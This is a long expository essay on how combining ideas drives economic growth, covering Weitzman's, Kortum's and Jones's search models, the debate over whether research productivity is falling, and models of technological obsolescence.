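The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that inventors avoid most of this work. Weitzman cites his essay "Mathematical Creation" (1908), and Clancy quotes from it extensively. Poincaré describes lying awake one night after drinking black coffee. Ideas collided in his head until pairs locked together, and by morning he had proved that a certain class of functions exists. Writing out the results took a few hours. He agreed that there are far too many combinations to examine one by one, but held that the inventor never has to: "The sterile combinations do not even present themselves to the mind of the inventor." He compares the inventor to an examiner who sees only candidates who have passed an earlier exam.

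Poincaré was describing his own mind, and he could not have counted combinations he never noticed. His account also comes from mathematics, where checking an idea may take only a few hours. Koppl and his co-authors take nearly the opposite view of technology, that progress comes more from tinkering than from reasoning. Felin and Singell side with Poincaré, though they credit conscious theories and experiments rather than unconscious thought. Edison fits both descriptions, since he used theory to decide what kind of filament to look for and still had to try thousands of materials.

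If Poincaré is right, useful ideas are cheaper than blind testing would suggest. If 100 of 10,000 pairs are useful and an inventor can dismiss nine tenths of the bad ones at a glance, 1,090 pairs are left to test. The hit rate rises from 1% to about 9%, and the cost of a useful idea falls from $100 million to about $11 million. Growth is faster but still exponential, because the new cost is also constant. Even with perfect judgment, a useful idea would still cost the $1 million it takes to build and try it. Better selection can therefore speed up growth in Weitzman's model but cannot make it explode unless the other steps also keep getting cheaper.

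Selection could also get worse as ideas accumulate. In a model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, researchers lose the ability to search a growing set of combinations, which slows growth.

### Does combination still matter?

Jones has a different objection, that combination plays almost no formal part in setting this model's growth rate. The algebra supports this, since the long-run rate depends on the shares of output that go to research and to capital, the production function and the cost of an idea, but not on the number of ideas in a combination. If inventors joined three or ten ideas at a time instead of two, the economy would run out of research money sooner, but its long-run growth rate would be the same.

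In the model, combination guarantees that the economy never runs out of ideas to test, and it shapes the path by which growth reaches its long-run rate. But the steady rate comes from the assumption that a given amount of output always buys the same number of ideas. Tsur and Zemel trace exponential growth to this linear relation. So the model gives a good reason why growth need not explode when the number of possibilities does, but it assumes the constant cost that makes growth steady.

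Weitzman also treats all useful ideas as equally valuable, whereas Jones counts only the best idea for each purpose. Jones also lets researchers sort through all possible combinations for free and pay only to develop the promising ones, much as Poincaré described. Clancy shows that Jones's result depends on this free sorting. If every combination cost money to examine, progress would slow down, because the number of combinations needed for each further improvement would grow faster than research budgets, which could grow only exponentially.

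## Better ideas become harder to find

If only the best idea for each purpose counts, a new lamp matters only when it beats the current best, and that gets harder with every improvement. Economists model this as a search in which each tested combination has a quality drawn at random from a probability distribution, and the economy uses only the best one found so far. Quality can mean the light a lamp gives per watt, the yield of a field or output per hour of work.

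The pace of progress then depends on how fast the number of draws grows and on how rare very good draws are.

### How often a record falls

Suppose researchers have tested K combinations whose qualities are independent draws from the same distribution. The next combination is as likely as any earlier one to be the best of all K + 1, so its chance of setting a record is 1/(K + 1), whatever the shape of the distribution. When K is large, this is about 1/K, so after 1,000 tests the chance is about one in 1,000. Jones compares this to temperatures in Palo Alto. If they have no trend or seasonal pattern, the chance that today is the hottest day yet after K days of measurements is about 1/K.

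Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records so far, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K, which is close to ln K + 0.58. A hundred tests produce about five records, and a million produce only about 14.

The figure of 1/K is an average over everything that could have happened in the first K tests. If an early test happened to be exceptionally good, the true chance is lower. Write F̄(x) for the tail probability, meaning the chance that a single draw exceeds x, and Z for the best quality after K draws. The chance that the next draw sets a record is then F̄(Z). Jones proves that for any continuous distribution, K times this chance settles into the same random pattern, with an average of one:

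Pr[K × F̄(Z) ≥ m] → e^(−m) as K grows.

After 1,000 tests, for example, there is a 37% probability that the next test's chance of setting a record is above 1 in 1,000, and a 5% probability that it is above 3 in 1,000.

The proof starts from the fact that the best of K draws, Z, is below x only if all K of them are, which has probability (1 − F̄(x))^K. If F̄(x) = m/K, then K × F̄(Z) is at least m exactly when Z is at most x, which has probability (1 − m/K)^K. This approaches e^(−m) as K grows. The shape of the distribution doesn't matter because F̄(x) gives only a draw's rank, the share of all possible draws that are better, and ranks are always spread evenly between 0 and 1.

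For growth, a rough version of the theorem is enough: F̄(Z) ≈ 1/K. After a million tests, the best idea is roughly a one-in-a-million idea. How good that idea is depends on the tail of the distribution.

### Kortum's thick tail

The economist Samuel Kortum built the first influential growth model on this logic in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997). He wanted to explain why US research employment had risen sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly flat. In several growth models of the time, the number of inventions was proportional to the number of researchers, so inventions should have risen sixfold too.

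In his model, researchers draw techniques for making a product, and they can patent a technique only if it beats every earlier one for that product. If research grows at a constant rate, g_K, the total number of draws per product, K, eventually grows at that rate too. Researchers then make g_K × K new draws per product each year, each with a chance of about 1/K of setting a record, which gives about g_K records per product per year. K cancels out, so patenting stays constant even though research keeps growing. A sixfold rise in research over 40 years is about 4.5% a year. At that rate, each product would get a new best technique about every 22 years.

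This holds for any search distribution, but steady productivity growth does not. If the number of records per year is constant, each record must improve quality by the same percentage on average, however good the current technique already is. In an earlier version of the model, Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, proved that only the Pareto distribution has this property. Its tail is

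F̄(x) = x^(−β), for x of 1 or more.

Records become rarer as technology improves, but they don't get smaller in percentage terms. With β = 2, for example, a quarter of the draws that beat 1 also beat 2, and a quarter of the draws that beat 100 also beat 200. *Innovation as a search process*, an exposition of Kortum's model, gives the average improvement as 1/(β − 1), which is 50% for β = 3 at every level of technology.

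Putting the Pareto tail into F̄(Z) ≈ 1/K gives Z^(−β) ≈ 1/K, so Z ≈ K^(1/β). The growth rate of the best quality is therefore

g = g_K/β.

A higher β means that the distribution of idea quality has a thinner tail, so each improvement takes more draws. With β = 2, doubling the quality of the best idea takes four times as many draws, so draws must grow by 4% a year for productivity to grow by 2%.

If the number of researchers stays constant, growth dies out. The total number of draws rises by the same amount every year, so after t years the chance of a record within the year is about 1/t. With β = 2, growth is about 5% in the tenth year and 0.5% in the hundredth. *Innovation as a search process* describes a case in which a constant number of researchers produces constant growth. In this case, researchers learn from existing technology where to look, so the lowest quality they might draw rises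 in proportion to the current best. But the proportion has to be exact. Growth would still fade if the distribution moved up slightly more slowly than technology, and it would explode if the distribution moved up slightly faster.

The Pareto tail is essential in Kortum's setting because exponential growth in the number of draws is too slow for a thinner one. Take the exponential distribution, with F̄(x) = e^(−θx). Setting this equal to 1/K gives

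Z = (ln K)/θ,

so if K grows by a constant percentage, quality rises by a constant amount. With θ = 1 and draws growing at 4%, quality gains 0.04 a year. Starting from a quality of 2, growth is 2% at first, 1% after 50 years and 0.5% after 150 years, when quality has reached 8. Over a period of that length, US income rose nearly 20-fold.

Even with the Pareto tail, Kortum had trouble matching the size of research's effect on productivity. Statistical studies of how productivity responds to accumulated research generally put 1/β below 0.1, so ten times as much research would raise productivity by about a quarter at most. With β based on such studies, his model attributes only 10 to 20% of productivity growth to industrial research. When he instead chose β to match the actual growth of research and productivity, the model predicted a larger share of people in research than the United States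 had.

### Jones's thin tail

Jones finds the Pareto assumption uncomfortable. Economists also observe Pareto distributions in city sizes, incomes and wealth, but they usually explain those distributions as a result of growth rather than assuming them. Jones asks whether faster growth in the number of draws could make up for a thinner tail.

In his model, researchers learn the quality of every recipe that N ingredients allow, so K = 2^N and ln K = N ln 2. With an exponential tail, the best quality is then

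Z = (N ln 2)/θ.

Quality is proportional to the number of ingredients, N. In the model, N grows because the number of researchers grows, and if N grows by 2% a year, so does quality. The number of draws grows combinatorially, but good draws are scarce in a thin tail, and these two effects cancel out.

The same calculation works for the Weibull distribution, whose tail is F̄(x) = e^(−x^β). The best quality is (N ln 2)^(1/β), and growth is

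g = g_N/β,

where g_N is the growth rate of the number of ingredients. The formula looks like Kortum's, and β again measures how thin the tail is. But in Kortum's model the draws grow exponentially, whereas here the ingredients do and the draws grow far faster.

The normal distribution behaves like a Weibull with β = 2. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example in which quality is normally distributed around zero, where zero means that people can't do the activity at all. One draw in two exceeds a quality of 0, about one in six exceeds 1, and about one in 3.5 million exceeds 5. The table continues the series and shows how many ingredients are needed for that many recipes.

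| Best quality so far | Draws per improvement, on average | Ingredients needed for that many recipes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 44 | 5 |
| 5 | 3.5 million | 22 |
| 10 | 1.3 × 10²³ | 77 |
| 20 | 3.6 × 10⁸⁸ | 294 |

Doubling quality from 5 to 10 takes about 10¹⁶ times as many draws but only 3.5 times as many ingredients. Doubling it again to 20 takes 3.8 times as many ingredients, and the factor approaches four for later doublings. If the number of ingredients grows by 4% a year, these two doublings take 32 and 34 years, and later ones take about 35. Doubling every 35 years means growing by about 2% a year, which is close to the US record.

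### Which tails give steady growth

Only some thin tails give this result. It depends on how much a slightly higher target lowers the chance of success. With a Pareto tail and β = 2, raising the target by 1% lowers the chance by about 2% at any level of quality. With a normal tail, it lowers the chance by about 23% at a quality of 5 and by 64% at a quality of 10. Jones proves that combinatorial draws lead to steady growth only if this sensitivity (the elasticity of the tail probability) rises as a power of quality, as it does for the normal distribution, where it rises with the square of quality.

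The table compares tails from thinnest to thickest, using the results Jones derives and the same formula for exponentially growing draws.

| Search distribution | Best quality after K draws grows like | If K grows exponentially | If K = 2^N and N grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gompertz | log(log K) | growth fades | linear, so percentage growth fades |
| Normal | √(log K) | growth fades | steady, g_N/2 |
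| Weibull | (log K)^(1/β) | growth fades if β is at least 1, and also if it is lower | steady, g_N/β |
| Exponential | log K | linear, so percentage growth fades | steady, g_N |
| Lognormal | e^√(log K) | growth fades slowly | explosive |
| Pareto | K^(1/β) | steady, g_K/β | explosive |

In the explosive cases, the percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially, but quality does not reach infinity in finite time as it does under hyperbolic growth. With 100 ingredients growing at 4% a year, researchers add four ingredients in a year, which multiplies the number of recipes by 16. If the distribution has a Pareto tail with β = 2, quality quadruples that year. With 200 ingredients, it rises 16-fold in a year.

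An even thicker tail could sustain growth with a constant number of researchers. If the logarithm of quality has a Pareto distribution with an exponent of one, a fixed number of draws a year is enough for exponential growth on average. Jones treats this as a curiosity, because such a tail would imply much larger differences in firm size than economists observe.

The lognormal case is more of a problem. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* defends the normal distribution by arguing that a combination's quality may be an average of many random influences, and such averages tend to be normal. But parts often multiply each other's effects. The efficiency of a power plant, for example, is the product of the efficiencies of its boiler, turbine and generator. When many random influences multiply, the logarithm of quality is a sum and tends to be normal, so quality itself tends to be lognormal.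 Growth would then be explosive if the number of draws grew combinatorially. Steady growth would require the number of draws to grow like e to the power of time squared, which is faster than exponential but slower than combinatorial. The recipes model thus makes a broader assumption than a Pareto tail, but it still needs tails of a particular kind.

It also requires that recipes can have any number of parts. If each ingredient is either in or out, the average recipe contains half of all ingredients, which would be 75,000 parts for the patent office's 150,000 subclasses. If recipes can have at most four parts, N ingredients allow roughly N⁴/24 recipes. When N grows exponentially, so does that number, and growth fades with a normal or exponential tail, as in Kortum's setting. For steady growth, the maximum number of parts would also have to keep growing exponentially. Jones cites evidence that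 patents combine more technologies than they used to, but this increase is enough only if it continues at an exponential pace.

Jones also assumes that the search distribution never changes. He defends this by treating all technologies people could ever invent as one fixed set of recipes. The smartphone could not have come before the telephone and the semiconductor, but that restricts only the order of discovery. Since new ideas can become ingredients, the model can allow for this order without changing the distribution.

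In Jones's model, improving ideas can weaken firms' incentive to pay for research. With an exponential tail, the average gap between the best and second-best recipes stays at 1/θ however good the best becomes. With θ = 1, the best recipe leads by about 10% at a quality of 10 but by only 1% at a quality of 100. If a firm can charge only for its lead over the next-best product, profits from innovation shrink toward zero, firms have less reason to do research, and growth declines. Jones shows that steady growth is still the best outcome for society in his model, so the problem is how markets reward inventors. He concludes that the theory needs a different account of profits. Kortum's model avoids this problem because its Pareto tail keeps the average percentage lead constant.

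### Who tests all the recipes?

The main objection to the recipes model is that, as Clancy points out, it assumes sorting through more recipes takes no extra effort. Each researcher evaluates a fixed number of new ingredients a year and learns the quality of every recipe that includes them. When the economy already has 100 ingredients, one more adds about 10³⁰ recipes. The next adds twice as many, but evaluating it takes the same research effort.

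Suppose instead that every test costs the same amount, that spending on tests grows by 4% a year and that quality has a normal distribution. Going from a quality of 5 to 6 takes 290 times as many tests in total, and therefore about 145 years. Going from 6 to 7 takes another 170 years, so growth slows toward zero. It would slow even faster if spending on tests depended on income, because research budgets would then grow more slowly as progress slowed.

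Cheaper tests help only a little. A machine that had tested a quintillion recipes a second since the Big Bang would by now have tried every combination of about 118 ingredients. With a thousand times as many tests, it would have covered only ten more ingredients. In the example with normally distributed quality, a thousandfold increase in tests raises the best quality once, from 5 to about 6.2. Even if the cost per test fell by a constant percentage every year, the number of tests would grow only exponentially, so the growth rate of the best quality would still decline.

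Jones replies that perhaps only the good ideas take time to evaluate. A bad one, such as chicken ice cream, can be rejected without a laboratory test. Similarly, the number of possible continuations in a chess game multiplies with every move ahead, yet grandmasters often find the move that a computer selects after searching billions of positions a second. Researchers would then have to work only on recipes that improve on the current best, and the number of those stays manageable. Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes from K to 2K. The chance of setting a new record falls from 1/(K + 1) for the first added recipe to 1/(2K) for the last, and these chances add up to about ln 2, or 0.69 improvements per ingredient for each product on average. This holds whether the ingredient adds a thousand recipes or 10³⁰. In the simplest version of the model, each researcher therefore has the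 same number of improvements to develop every year.

This explains how researchers could develop the best recipes, but not how they find them. The model assumes that each recipe's quality is independent of all the others. If that were literally true, neither a recipe's parts nor similar recipes would help anyone guess its quality, and every recipe would need its own test. Chess players can ignore most moves because similar positions tend to have similar strengths and weaknesses. If inventors can ignore most recipes in the same way, the qualities of related recipes must be correlated, and a million variations on a bad idea then count for far fewer than a million independent draws. Jones leaves correlation for future work, though he expects his result to hold if the correlation disappears quickly as recipes share fewer parts. But the faster it disappears, the less researchers can learn about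 other recipes from testing one.

Researchers must also keep getting better at choosing which recipes to examine. If they can examine only a fixed number for each new ingredient, the share they examine halves each time, and they must reject the rest unseen. Larger teams may help, and Jones notes that research teams have grown. He suggests that evaluating the best recipes may take more people, which in his model would slow the growth of N. The growth rate could then be lower but still constant, provided the extra effort rises only as a power of N and not in proportion to the number of recipes.

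If selection cannot keep up and every test has a cost, steady growth needs a Pareto tail, as Kortum assumed.

### The measured fall in research productivity

Both models predict that steady growth takes more and more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by measuring research productivity, which is the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology growing at a constant percentage rate.

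Bloom and his co-authors' best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. This growth of around 35% a year stayed steady for nearly half a century. But sustaining it took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year. Research productivity fell by around 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85% of the publicly traded firms sampled, by an average of about 10% a year, although Bloom and his co-authors consider the data on firms less reliable.

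Falling research productivity in existing products would not matter for overall growth if inventors kept opening new fields, as when electric power followed steam. Bloom and colleagues therefore also look at the whole US economy. They measure research effort by dividing research spending by the earnings of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Most of that fall reflects the increase in effort, while slower growth in the economy's productivity accounts for a factor of less than two.

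Research productivity can fall rapidly even when a field isn't running out of ideas quickly. In Kortum's formula, β is the growth rate of research divided by the growth rate of the technology. For chips that is 6.8% over 35%, or about 0.2, so doubling the density of a chip took only about 14% more cumulative research. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which disputes the title claim of Bloom and colleagues, reports that crop yields grew 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. That puts β between about 3 and 5, so doubling a yield would take roughly 8 to 40 times as much research. Research productivity fell faster in chips because chips improved much faster. Bloom and colleagues similarly suggest that the sharp decline in semiconductors may result from the massive expansion of research there.

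The chip figures also conflict with a literal reading of Kortum's model. With a Pareto tail and β near 0.2, records would be rare and huge, and each would typically multiply density by around 200. Actual chips improved through many much smaller steps. A thin tail with a combinatorial number of draws fits this pattern better because it produces frequent small records. A distribution that shifts upward as engineers learn would also fit better.

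Bloom and colleagues measure how hard it is to keep a technology growing exponentially, not how many distinct ideas researchers have. They acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper.

### More patents per research dollar

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) separately estimate how research spending relates to patents, their measure of ideas, and how patents relate to growth. They use US Census data on private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. In these data, too, research spending roughly triples while growth in sales per worker stays fairly flat.

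But patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose by about half. Among publicly traded firms alone, the ratio fell, which may help explain why earlier studies found a decline. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10% more on research tended to get about 2.5% more patents, and by the 2010s it tended to get nearly 5% more. Adjusting research spending for consumer prices instead of researchers' wages does not explain the difference from Bloom and colleagues. If skilled wages rose faster than prices, adjusting for wages would show a smaller increase in research and an even larger increase in patents per unit of research.

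Fort and colleagues also check whether firms get fewer patents over time for a given amount of research. They find a clear downward trend in only two of 18 versions of the test, but one of those two uses the most direct measures, patents granted and reported research spending. The versions based on citations or on "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, show no steady decline. Breakthroughs per research dollar rose during the computer and internet boom, then fell, but ended higher than they began.

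The link from patents to growth did not weaken either. When a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in the first period and 3.7 points faster in the last. The decline after the early 2000s was in growth common to all patenting firms and unrelated to their own patents. The paper suggests that firms may now benefit less from each other's ideas, but does not test this directly.

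These results conflict with Bloom and colleagues less than the titles suggest. In the simplest version of Jones's recipes model, the number of improvements per researcher is constant, but research productivity falls because each improvement raises quality by a smaller percentage than the last. The total number of improvements is proportional to N, while quality grows like N to the power 1/β, so a 1% increase in the number of improvements always raises quality by 1/β percent. The link between patents and productivity growth can therefore stay stable even as exponential growth gets harder to sustain. The model does not explain why the link in the data grew stronger, and correlations within firms may also reflect other changes that raise both patents and sales.

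Asterisk's essay concludes instead that markets have become worse at rewarding good ideas. It cites research showing that less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones, and that the stock market now values the average patent less. The shift in market share supports this explanation, but the lower value of patents fits both explanations, since smaller improvements would also be worth less. Weak competition could also explain slow growth in farm yields, if farmers fail to buy better seeds. That explanation is much less convincing for Moore's law, because transistor density measures what the best chips achieve, not how widely people use them.

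Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, measured the effect of research on productivity in manufacturing directly, without counting patents, and found that this effect rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. The rise is harder to reconcile with a shrinking supply of ideas, and smaller steps per patent cannot explain it. But a single firm's return includes sales it wins from competitors, so it can rise without an equal gain for the industry.

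## Old technologies stop being combined

Inventors draw mainly on recent technology. Hardly anyone designing a phone today, for example, tries to combine it with a telegraph key. Most of the models so far, however, assume that an invention can serve as a part for later ones forever. If old inventions drop out of use, the stock of usable parts grows more slowly than the total number of inventions. *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2016) works out how quickly inventions must age to prevent an explosion.

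### Two meanings of obsolescence

A technology can become obsolete because people stop using it or because inventors stop building on it. *How High Are the Giants' Shoulders* (Caballero and Jaffe, 1993) treats these as separate effects of new ideas. New products make older ones less valuable to the firms that sell them, and new knowledge makes older knowledge less useful for further research. Only the second effect reduces the number of parts that inventors can combine.

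Typewriters have disappeared from offices, but laptops still use their keyboard layout. Nails, by contrast, are everywhere but may have almost no effect on new inventions, as Lee, Kempes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Synthesis of innovation and obsolescence*. They also note that some lost technologies can return, as vinyl records did, while others, such as Roman cement, may be lost permanently.

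The two kinds of obsolescence can also change at different rates. In data on 567 large US firms from 1965 to 1981, Caballero and Jaffe find that a firm that invented nothing lost on average about 4% of its value a year relative to its industry. In the drug industry, the loss was about 25%. The average loss across industries fell from 7% a year in the mid-1960s to 2% in the late 1970s. They estimate from patent citations that knowledge lost its usefulness for research at a roughly constant rate during the 1970s.

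### Slow ageing

In the model of Solé and his co-authors, an invention's age is the number of inventions that people have made since. If N is the total so far, invention number τ has age N − τ. Its weight, meaning how readily it enters new combinations, falls as a power of its age:

weight = (N − τ)^(−γ).

If γ is zero, inventions never age. With γ = 0.5, an invention with 10,000 successors has a tenth of the weight of one with 100. Adding up the weights of all inventions gives the usable stock, S. For γ below one, it is

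S = N^(1−γ)/(1 − γ).

If each new invention combines k parts, the number of new inventions per year is proportional to S to the power k:

dN/dt = μS^k = μN^(k(1−γ))/(1 − γ)^k.

This is the general growth law again, with an exponent of k(1 − γ). Growth is explosive if the exponent is above one, which means

k > 1/(1 − γ).

When inventions combine in pairs (k = 2), growth is exactly exponential only if γ = 0.5. The usable stock is then 2√N, or 200 parts after 10,000 inventions and 2,000 after a million, and squaring it gives dN/dt = 4μN. If growth starts at 2% a year and γ = 0.4, the rate rises to 5% after 150 years, and the formula predicts an infinite number of inventions after 250 years. With γ = 0.6, the rate falls to 1.25% after 150 years and keeps falling.

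The value of γ needed for steady growth also depends on the number of parts in each invention. It is 2/3 for three parts and 3/4 for four. The model doesn't connect the speed of ageing to the number of parts, so if inventors started combining more technologies at a time, growth would explode unless ageing happened to speed up by the right amount.

The patent record gives little reason to expect such a match. In the 2014 version of their paper, Solé and colleagues estimated the exponent for US patents at about 1 during the Industrial Revolution, 0.5 for most of the period until the late twentieth century, and between 1.5 and 2 after that. If inventors combine pairs, γ must have risen from 0.5 to 0.75 and then dropped to 0.25 or less. The drop would mean that ageing slowed drastically, but Caballero and Jaffe estimate that the amount of older knowledge each new patent makes obsolete fell by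 only about 10% between 1970 and 1990. Solé and colleagues also fitted a hyperbolic curve to recent patents, which reached infinity in 2027. In the 2016 version, they left out this fit and wrote that the model is not meant to reproduce the patent series.

### Fast ageing

Solé and his co-authors also consider exponential ageing, in which an invention loses a constant share λ of its weight with every later invention. Each new invention then adds one part to the usable stock and removes a share λ of what was there:

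dS/dN = 1 − λS, so S = (1 − e^(−λN))/λ.

The number of usable technologies never exceeds 1/λ, no matter how many are invented. The table uses the paper's example, where λ is two in a million and inventors combine technologies two at a time.

| Inventions so far | Usable stock | New inventions per period | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 20 | 0.4% |
| 50,000 | 48,000 | 1,800 | 3.6% |
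| 630,000 | 358,000 | 103,000 | 16% |
| 5 million | 500,000 | 200,000 | 4% |
| 20 million | 500,000 | 200,000 | 1% |

At first almost every invention is still usable, and growth is hyperbolic. Later, new inventions only replace those that become unusable, so the stock of usable inventions stays constant. The number of new inventions per period then stops rising, and the total grows linearly. Solé and his co-authors call the growing mass of unusable inventions a "black hole". Combining more parts at a time raises the level at which the number of new inventions per period settles, but the number still stays constant after that, because any power of a constant stock is also constant.

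A steep enough power law can have the same effect. If γ is above one and age is counted from one, the total weight of all inventions stays below a fixed limit, no matter how many there are. At γ = 1.6, for example, the total never exceeds about 2.3 times the weight of the newest invention.

In another version of the paper's model, new inventions come from modifying single inventions as well as from combining pairs. Growth is then close to exponential for about 50 periods, mostly because of modifications, and speeds up once pairs become the main source of growth. Ageing eventually makes growth linear. As in the TAP variant with a long steady phase, the steady, near-exponential growth comes before the acceleration.

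### Ageing by the calendar

The outcome changes completely if parts age by the year. Suppose that inventors combine pairs and that a fixed share δ of the usable stock lapses every year, however many inventions people make. Then

dS/dt = μS² − δS.

The percentage growth rate is μS − δ. It is zero at S = δ/μ, negative below that level and positive above it. A stock that starts below the threshold shrinks toward nothing. One that starts above it grows, which raises its growth rate further, and it reaches infinity at

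t = −(1/δ) ln(1 − δ/(μS₀)),

where S₀ is the stock at the start. In the earlier example, 100 inventions whose pairs add 2% a year reach infinity after 50 years. If 1% of the stock lapses each year, it takes 69 years, and at 1.9% it takes 158. At 2.1% the stock dies out instead.

The extinction term in the TAP equation, which Cortês and colleagues also use to model obsolescence, creates the same kind of threshold. Steel and colleagues proved that the stock must explode or die out even if the extinction rate varies over time, as long as the rate stays below some fixed ceiling.

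Steady growth would require the lapse rate to keep rising with the stock. If pairs added 5% a year to the usable stock in 1900 and 3% lapsed, the stock would grow by 2% a year. At that rate, it would be about six times as large by 1990 and pairs would add about 30% a year, so about 28% would have to lapse each year to keep growth at 2%. Caballero and Jaffe estimate that the actual rate of knowledge obsolescence rose from about 3% to between 10% and 12% over those 90 years, which is much less than this model requires.

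If parts age with each later invention, a tenfold rise in the rate of invention also makes them obsolete ten times as fast, so the usable stock stays within its limit. If they age by the year, faster invention doesn't make them obsolete any sooner, and a sufficiently rapid burst of invention adds parts faster than old ones are lost.

### Which clock fits the evidence

Caballero and Jaffe compared two ways of measuring a patent's age, in years and in the number of later patents. They used a random sample of 12,592 US patents granted between 1975 and 1992, with their citations to patents as far back as 1900. Their model's squared errors were about 30% lower when they counted age in later patents. This measure also explains why patents became obsolete faster over the century, since inventors were filing more patents each year.

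Scientific papers show a similar pattern. *Attention decay in science* (Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues, 2015) found that citations to a paper usually peak two to seven years after publication and then decline, and that this decline has sped up over the decades. But when time is measured by the number of papers published instead of in years, the rate of decline is about the same in every period.

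*Fame and Obsolescence* (Higham, Governale and colleagues, 2016) followed US patents granted in 1998 and found that, after the first few years, ageing cuts a patent's citation rate to about 37% of its earlier level every five to six years. This estimate allows for the tendency of much-cited patents to attract further citations. The result supports fast ageing. It also seems to favor ageing with calendar time over ageing with the number of new patents, but a single group of patents followed for less than ten years can hardly separate the two, because new patents keep arriving as the years pass.

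*Modeling innovation by a kinetic description of the patent citation system*, by Csárdi, Strandburg and colleagues, measures a patent's age by the number of patents issued after it and finds a power law instead. In data on more than two million US patents, the chance of being cited peaks after about 200,000 later patents, which took some 15 months to accumulate in the late 1990s, and then falls with an exponent of about 1.6. The paper emphasizes the long tail because even long-ignored patents can attract citations again. Since the exponent is above one, however, the usable stock still stays bounded in the model of Solé and his co-authors. A simulation by Csárdi and colleagues that also favored much-cited patents gave a roughly constant total too.

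The average number of earlier patents cited by a patent rose from 4.7 in 1975 to 10.7 in 1999. If inventors were drawing on more earlier work, the stock of usable technologies was growing even though older ones were falling out of use. But Caballero and Jaffe think that most of the increase in citations they observed came from changes in citation practice, such as computer searches.

Citations may also exaggerate how fast parts become obsolete. Engineers put transistors in almost every new device without citing the original patents, and over 80% of technologies still appear in new patents. A patent can therefore stop attracting citations while the technology it introduced remains widely used. Ageing could be too slow to stop an explosion when measured by whole technologies instead of individual patents.

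Lee and colleagues point out that when resources are limited, giving up an old technology frees people and money for new ones. Keeping an old technology can also lead to inventions. At an MIT laboratory, the director insisted on an older type of gyroscope after the rest of the industry had moved on, and the staff had to improve precision machining, measurement and clean-room techniques to keep up. The models leave out both effects because they treat an old technology only as a possible part of new inventions.

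### From a constant number of inventions to income

Obsolescence can therefore prevent an explosion if parts age quickly with each new invention. If parts age with each passing year instead, obsolescence creates a threshold between decline and explosion. Obsolescence keeps the stock of inventions growing at a constant percentage rate only if the speed of ageing happens to match the number of parts, or if yearly losses rise exactly in step with the stock.

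Income could still grow steadily with a capped stock of usable technologies if each invention raised productivity by the same percentage. In Caballero and Jaffe's model, each new idea improves quality by a fixed proportion, and faster invention makes old knowledge obsolete just quickly enough to leave researchers' productivity unchanged. A fixed number of researchers can then sustain constant growth. But obsolescence only keeps the number of ideas from exploding. The steady percentage comes from the assumption about quality, which conflicts with the thin-tailed distributions in Jones's model.

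The cancellation is also exact only if inventors learn of each other's work immediately. Caballero and Jaffe estimate that this takes between one and two years on average, and the delay doesn't shrink when invention speeds up. With obsolescence at 7% a year, their average for the century, their formula implies that the delay deprives researchers of about 9% of the knowledge they could otherwise use. If invention were ten times as fast, they would lose half, because many inventions would be obsolete before researchers learned of them.

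They also estimate that, after allowing for obsolescence, the average idea from the start of the century contributed about five times as much to later inventions as a recent one. As a result, the usable stock of knowledge shrank by about 30% between 1960 and 1990. These estimates depend on the assumption that the rise in citations per patent reflects changes in citation practice. If they are right, producing as many new ideas in 1990 as in 1960 took over 40% more research.

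## The number of researchers sets the pace

US research effort rose by much more than that. In semi-endogenous growth theory, technology has kept growing only because of this rise. Growth is steady when the number of researchers grows steadily, and it fades when that number stops growing, no matter how many combinations remain untried.

The theory starts from the fact, emphasized by Paul Romer, that any number of people can use the same idea at once. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use the same spreadsheet program. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person, as Charles Jones (2022) explains in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. More people searching for ideas means a larger stock and a higher income per person.

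### The research equation

In the recipes model, N is the number of ingredients whose recipes researchers have evaluated. Jones assumes that it grows according to

dN/dt = αR^λ N^φ,

where R is the number of researchers and α is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplication. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers evaluate twice as many new ingredients. If it is 0.75, they evaluate only 68% more, because some of them repeat each other's work.

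The exponent φ measures how past work affects present research. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries help, as better microscopes helped biologists. If it is negative, research gets harder because earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries (fishing out). If it is zero, the two effects cancel. With a constant number of researchers, the equation is the same as the general growth law of Solé and colleagues, so growth fades if φ is below 1, as Jones assumes it is.

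To find the long-run rate, divide both sides by N:

growth rate of N = αR^λ / N^(1−φ).

This stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate. The top grows at λgR, where gR is the growth rate of research effort, and the bottom grows at (1−φ)gN. Setting them equal gives

gN = λgR/(1−φ).

Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, λ is 0.75 and φ is 0. The number of ingredients then grows by 3% a year. If β, which measures the thinness of the tail, is 1.5, productivity grows by 3%/1.5, or 2% a year.

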